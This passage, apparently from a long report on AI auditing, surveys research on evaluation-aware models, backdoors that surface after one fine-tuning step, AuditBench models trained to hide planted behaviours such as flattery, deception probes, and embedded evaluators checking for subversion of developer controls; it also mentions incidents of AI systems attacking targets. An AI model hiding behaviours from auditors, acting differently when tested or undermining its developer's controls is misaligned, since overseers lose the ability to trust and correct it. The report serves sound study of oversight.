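- A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on those cues. It doesn't have to recognise tests reliably or intend to deceive anyone.
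- Two hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable under E if they give the same probability to everything the auditor might observe.

The theorem concerns two hypotheses, θ and θ′, that satisfy

π_θ(a | h, z) = π_θ′(a | h, z)

for every interaction in H_E and every cue that appears in testing, but differ elsewhere. No behavioural test within E can tell them apart. The proof is short. The probability of a test record depends only on what the auditor asks and how the model responds at each step. Both are the same under θ and θ′, so every possible record is equally likely under either.

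The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. It assumes that two hypotheses agree on everything the auditor can see, and concludes that the auditor can't tell them apart. It doesn't require evaluation awareness. A forum post, *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, gives the example of a look-up table that contains the right answer to every test question and nothing else. The table would pass the test and fail everywhere else, although it can't recognise a test.

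The theorem also requires the auditor to identify the model's complete behaviour, which is more than most audits need. If tests come from the same mix as real use and the model can't tell the difference, 3,000 clean tests still give an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, even though countless hypotheses fit the record. Evaluation awareness undermines this weaker conclusion too. Even if the auditor copies real prompts word for word, the model might answer them differently if something else reveals that it is being tested.

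How differently depends on how good the cues are. Santos-Grueiro proves that the gap V between a model's behaviour in tests and in use satisfies

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information that everything the model sees, Z, carries about whether it is in a test or in use, R. V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any type of response. If the model sees nothing that distinguishes the two, V is zero. Suppose its cues point to the right answer 55% of the time, both in tests and in use. The formula then limits the gap to about 10 percentage points. That is a real restriction, but it is 100 times the 0.1% that the auditor hoped to establish.

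### How realistic is the problem?

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. The grid has a bridge that always has guardrails in testing but has them only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 runs each, the two agents failed about equally often in testing (0.009% and 0.008% of the time), but in use the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A few tests without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, so the example illustrates poor test coverage as much as evaluation awareness.

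Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless label when its instructions mentioned evaluation and another when they mentioned deployment. It gave the right label every time on new prompts, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In 1,440 of those cases the instructions indicated deployment, and it gave the deployment label once. The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording and had little general ability to recognise a test.

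The paper argues that this experiment answers the common objection that training favours simple behaviour and so would rarely produce a model that acts differently in tests. But the model learned to switch because Santos-Grueiro trained it to. The experiment shows that such models are possible and fairly easy to make on purpose, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless, that good behaviour in a test implies deception, or that benchmarks are invalid for the situations they cover.

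Some evidence suggests that current models respond to these cues. Claude Mythos 5 became more careful once Anthropic's researchers told it plainly that its target was real. Models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study often recognised paired-input tests, but this had no clear effect on their answers.

The Mythos 5 result shows that a test the model took for a simulation could make it look more dangerous than it would be in use, which is the opposite of the usual worry. An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test result is too favourable. Comparing violation rates in tests with those in a sample of real use would be more informative, if the real prompts are similar to the test prompts and the sample is large enough to show the violations.

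### Can a clean record survive an update?

Developers keep training their models after release, and customers often adapt them to their own needs. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's current outputs can guarantee how it will behave after such an update.

One theorem concerns a set O of forbidden input-output pairs. A model is O-aligned if it never produces a forbidden output for its paired input. It is V-robust if it also stays O-aligned after one training step, of any size, on a set of examples V. The theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, an O-aligned model isn't necessarily V-robust, and even unlimited queries can't establish that it is. This holds even when V is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

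The reason is that different internal numbers, or weights, can produce identical outputs and still respond differently to training. Take two tiny models that multiply their input by two weights. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both return exactly the number they receive, so no query can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a single example, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. With a standard squared-error loss and a step size of 0.1, the results are:

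| | Weights before | Output for 1, before | Weights after | Output for 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Second model | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

The general proof does the same with matrices, replacing two layers W₂W₁ with (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁), where A is any invertible matrix. The A's cancel, so the outputs don't change, but the effect of a training step does. Bakman and colleagues show that someone could choose A so that one step produces a forbidden output. In a shorter summary of the work, they add that with a hidden layer of width h, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden pairs, so larger models can contain more hidden misbehaviour.

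Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After one training step on harmless data, these models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten, and gave dishonest answers. The researchers had trained the models to do this, so the experiments don't show how common the problem is. But the researchers cite earlier work in which harmless training weakened the safeguards of ordinary models.

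The theorem concerns predictions about a future model. After an update, an auditor can test the new version, and those tests are as informative as the original ones. In practice, though, outside auditors may not know when a model has changed, and repeating a full audit every week is expensive.

### Detecting a change

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a less demanding check that needs only outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and scores each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the two models differ.

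The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each prompt, the auditor multiplies the stake by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where b and b′ are the scores of the original and current models. The function φ is a small neural network that the auditor trains on the earlier results to tell the two sets of scores apart. If the scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, and the stake has no tendency to grow. If they differ, φ can learn to exploit the difference.

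The auditor reports a change if the stake reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening when nothing has changed is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Doing the same with an ordinary significance test would produce too many false alarms. If the stake grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. A version of the test with a tolerance setting ignores changes too small to matter.

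To try out the test, Richter and colleagues weakened the safety training of three small models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. It raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time when only the random choice of words differed.

This only partly answers Bakman and colleagues, because it detects a change after the update but can't predict one. The auditor also needs continued access to the original model or a stored set of its answers. The test covers only the behaviour the auditor scores, on the prompts the auditor sends. If an update changed the model's answer to one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 prompts would include none of the affected prompts 82% of the time.

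## What does access beyond outputs add?

An auditor can use Richter and colleagues' test to detect that a model has changed, but not to identify the cause. To find the cause, the auditor might read the developer's records of the update, examine the model's weights, or ask the people who trained it. Each source provides different information, so access to only one may not be enough.

### Outcomes, logs, records and staff

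An auditor who has repayment records can run the outcome test and the robust outcome test on a lending model, but still has to deal with selective labels and infra-marginality. The auditor also can't determine from outcome data which outcome is the right one, for example whether it was cost or illness in Obermeyer and colleagues' health-care study.

Usage logs show what people ask a model. A bank could learn from its logs how many customers write in Welsh, for example. An auditor can also use logs to check for evaluation awareness, by comparing violation rates in tests and in ordinary use. But logs contain only the requests people have sent, and they leave out much of the context, such as whether a password reset request came from the account's owner or a thief.

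The period the logs cover also matters. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor would need records of how the developer used the model internally.

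Training data and development documents show what a developer tried to teach a model. For the health-care tool, they would show the decision to predict costs. Documents can also reveal intent, for example if a memo shows that managers chose the diploma rule to keep Black employees out. But training data doesn't establish what the model learned. A chatbot may have learned the wrong poverty rate even though the correct one was in its training data.

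Staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down and point an auditor to problems the auditor hadn't thought of. They can also be wrong about their own models, as Anthropic's researchers were in their first explanation of the Claude attacks.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues call access to documents, source code and training data "outside-the-box" access. Grey-box access reveals part of a system's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible word. White-box access reveals all of them and also lets the user train the model further.

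Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries partly because an auditor can't use them to study a system's components separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model itself declines or because a separate filter blocks the request first. The refusals look the same, but if only the filter is blocking the request, a customer who builds a product on the model without the filter would get an answer. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

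White-box access gives an auditor better ways to search for failures. The auditor can use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the system, to move step by step towards an input that makes the model break a rule. An auditor with only outputs must guess inputs or rely on slower searches. Further training can also uncover harmful abilities that a model doesn't normally display. An auditor with white-box access to Bakman and colleagues' two tiny models could read their different weights and try the update on a copy.

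Companies worry that access beyond outputs would let others steal their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights, or work in a secure room under legal restrictions. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, but Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

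Internal evidence still needs interpretation. Suppose an auditor finds that a lending model's internal activity encodes each applicant's race, inferred from the application. The model's decision may not depend on that information. To find out, the auditor could alter that part of the activity and see whether the decision changes, much as an auditor without internal access would change the name on the application. Neither experiment can show whether relying on an input linked to group membership was justified.

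### What queries can establish

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to send a system chosen inputs and see its outputs. Their main reason is that this evidence definitely concerns the system itself. Biased training data may or may not produce a biased model, but if a hiring tool rejects an applicant, nobody can dispute that the tool did so. The same tests also work after a company changes its training methods, cost relatively little to repeat, and don't require the company to reveal trade secrets.

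Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first seems. They accept that queries aren't always enough, and that auditors may also need output probabilities or other information. But they doubt that full access to the training process is often necessary, partly because a standard audit can't be tailored to every system's design.

The suggestion that regulators could presume a violation is part of a broader translation of legal claims into statistical tests. Whoever wants to overturn the test's presumption carries the burden of proof, and the test's permitted rate of false findings serves as the standard of proof.

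Suppose a rule allows a gap of at most five percentage points between the rates at which a hiring tool selects two groups. Both rates are close to 50%, and the test allows a 5% chance of wrongly overturning the presumption. The table shows the measured gap each side would need.

| Applications per group | To prove a violation, if the law presumes compliance | To prove compliance, if the law presumes a violation |
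|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 8.7 points | Below 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | Above 6.2 points | Below 3.8 points |
| 100,000 | Above 5.4 points | Below 4.6 points |

With 1,000 applications per group, a measured gap of three or seven points proves neither compliance nor a violation, so whoever carries the burden of proof loses. A developer who must prove compliance therefore has a reason to allow more tests, while one who is presumed compliant has a reason to allow fewer.

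The number of queries an auditor needs depends on the true gap, which nobody knows before the audit, so a regulator can't choose the right number in advance. If the law presumes a violation, a tool with a true gap of two points needs about 3,400 applications per group for an 80% chance of passing, and a tool with a gap of four points needs about 31,000. An auditor could keep testing until the answer is clear, but if the true gap is almost exactly five points, that may take more queries than anyone can run.

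### A contest between auditing tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors with access to a model's internals find hidden behaviour more reliably than auditors without it. The test used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly opposing AI regulation. All the models started as Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download.

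The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with artificial documents. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Before this second stage, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in response to about 51% of direct questions, and those trained on conversations did so for about 9%. The more effective of the two methods cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

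An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. In every configuration, it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions. At the end of each audit, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools | How they work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The agent asks questions and sets instructions | About 37% success |
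| Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes varied prompts, and the target model invents user messages or continues plain text | Above 50% success |
| Activation oracles | A model describes the target's internal activity in words | Best internal tool; beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours in one easier group of models |
| Steering | The agent samples answers while altering the target's internal activity | Next-best internal tool; beat chat on 6 behaviours |
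| Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens | These translate internal activity into features or likely words | Limited help |

The best tools needed only outputs. In one case, the model had been made to give glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and respond normally to everyone else. An auditor who didn't think of claiming to work at Anthropic would see nothing unusual. But when the agent had the model invent user messages, some began by saying that the writer was an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent these messages back to the model and saw the difference in its responses.

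This still requires more control than some outside auditors have. An auditor using an ordinary chatbot may not be able to make the underlying model write the user's side of the conversation.

Internal tools sometimes succeeded where conversation failed. In one group of models, the agent never discovered the opposition to AI regulation by chatting, but found it 88% of the time with activation oracles. Overall, though, these tools helped mainly with the easier targets, and less with models that had learned the behaviour from conversations or had undergone the stronger training against confessing.

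Some of the problem lay with the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced clear evidence of the planted behaviour when tested on their own, but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The agent tended to go back to chatting after using a good tool only five or ten times, follow false leads, or dismiss the behaviour as incidental when it saw it. A human expert might get more out of the same tools, so these results don't show that internals are inherently less informative than outputs.

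### Finding a behaviour and certifying its absence

Santos-Grueiro proved that no behavioural test can distinguish two models that are normatively indistinguishable under it. The benchmark doesn't contradict this, because the theorem concerns behaviours that never show up, and a planted behaviour that shows up in an audit is distinguishable by definition.

An auditor also can't judge from the success rates alone how much to trust a clean result. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it half the time and never accuses a normal model. A clean audit then lowers the chance that a model has the behaviour from 10% to about 5%. If each repeat had an independent 50% chance of finding it, a few more clean audits would bring that chance close to zero. But if the audit always finds half of the behaviours and never finds the other half, the chance stays at about 5% however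 often the auditor repeats it. The benchmark includes behaviours that an audit can miss every time, such as the opposition to AI regulation that chatting never revealed.

The assumption that audits never accuse normal models is also generous. The agent could submit ten guesses, and as many as nine could be wrong without lowering the success rate. In a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and if the model is normal, all ten guesses would be false alarms.

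Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not apply when an auditor has access to a model's internals, since two models with the same outputs can differ inside. But the auditor still can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour without knowing what every possible hidden behaviour would look like in the weights.

### Rules that require more than tests can show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments have started to require evidence that tests can't provide. They define an audit gap as the difference between the access a rule's evidence presupposes and the access independent auditors can usually get. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and discussed seven in detail. Four of their ratings are as follows:

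| Rule | Evidence it relies on | Can independent auditors check it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behaviour and documents | Partly |
| California's SB-53 | Behaviour and documents | Not with the access they now have |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Partly |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Yes for some claims, partly for others |

The European and Californian laws rely on the same kinds of evidence but get different ratings, because Seth and Sankarapu think California's claims about catastrophic capabilities assume that someone has looked inside the model. These ratings involve judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also acknowledge that a company can comply with a law by assessing itself, even when outsiders can't verify the result.

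Their distinction between types of claim is more useful than the ratings. They consider tests sufficient to show that a model has a particular capability or to put limits on its bias, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective or never deceives anyone. This is consistent with the rule of three and Srivastava's bounds.

Seth and Sankarapu propose that companies supplement tests with internal evidence. A company that claims its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons would provide three results:

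- a probe, or simple formula, that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a request should trigger a refusal
- an experiment showing that disabling certain components makes the model refuse much less often
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent auditor would reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the attempt failed. The researchers think part of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models.

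The evidence for probes is promising. In one cited study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probes would raise about 10,000 false alarms and roughly 97 correct ones, so an auditor would have to check each flagged response another way. The probes also needed access to model internals, which independent auditors don't have under current laws.

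The proposal could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe may give reproducible results without measuring the mechanism that controls the model's behaviour, and a developer could train a model to pass. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their plan and answer that three independent lines of evidence would be harder to fake than one. If the pilot fails, they want governments to require narrower claims. That seems sensible, particularly given how little the internal tools helped with the benchmark's harder models.

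### Auditors inside the companies

In their ratings, Seth and Sankarapu assume the access that outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions to the team's reports but can't veto them.

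Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead see that information and publish their conclusions.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says that METR will look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed, and that Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

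Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's controls. The four claims they plan to assess call for different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records |
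| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Outputs |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Usage logs and flagged incidents |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Written reasoning and monitoring systems |

An outside auditor who can only query the model could investigate only the second claim, and a clean result would have the usual limits. The third claim is about a finite set of past events, so searching complete logs could in principle settle it, if the searchers can recognise subversion.

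The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access its staff have is "not comparable" to an employee's. They have six weeks with a handful of models, the models' unedited written reasoning and selected internal tests. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

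Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

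### What the public gets to see

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators disclosed them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

Under its agreement, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

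Transluce's pilot includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce can't publish results about such models. It will send a complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot, which removes one possible source of pressure, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might have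 reached a different view.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.
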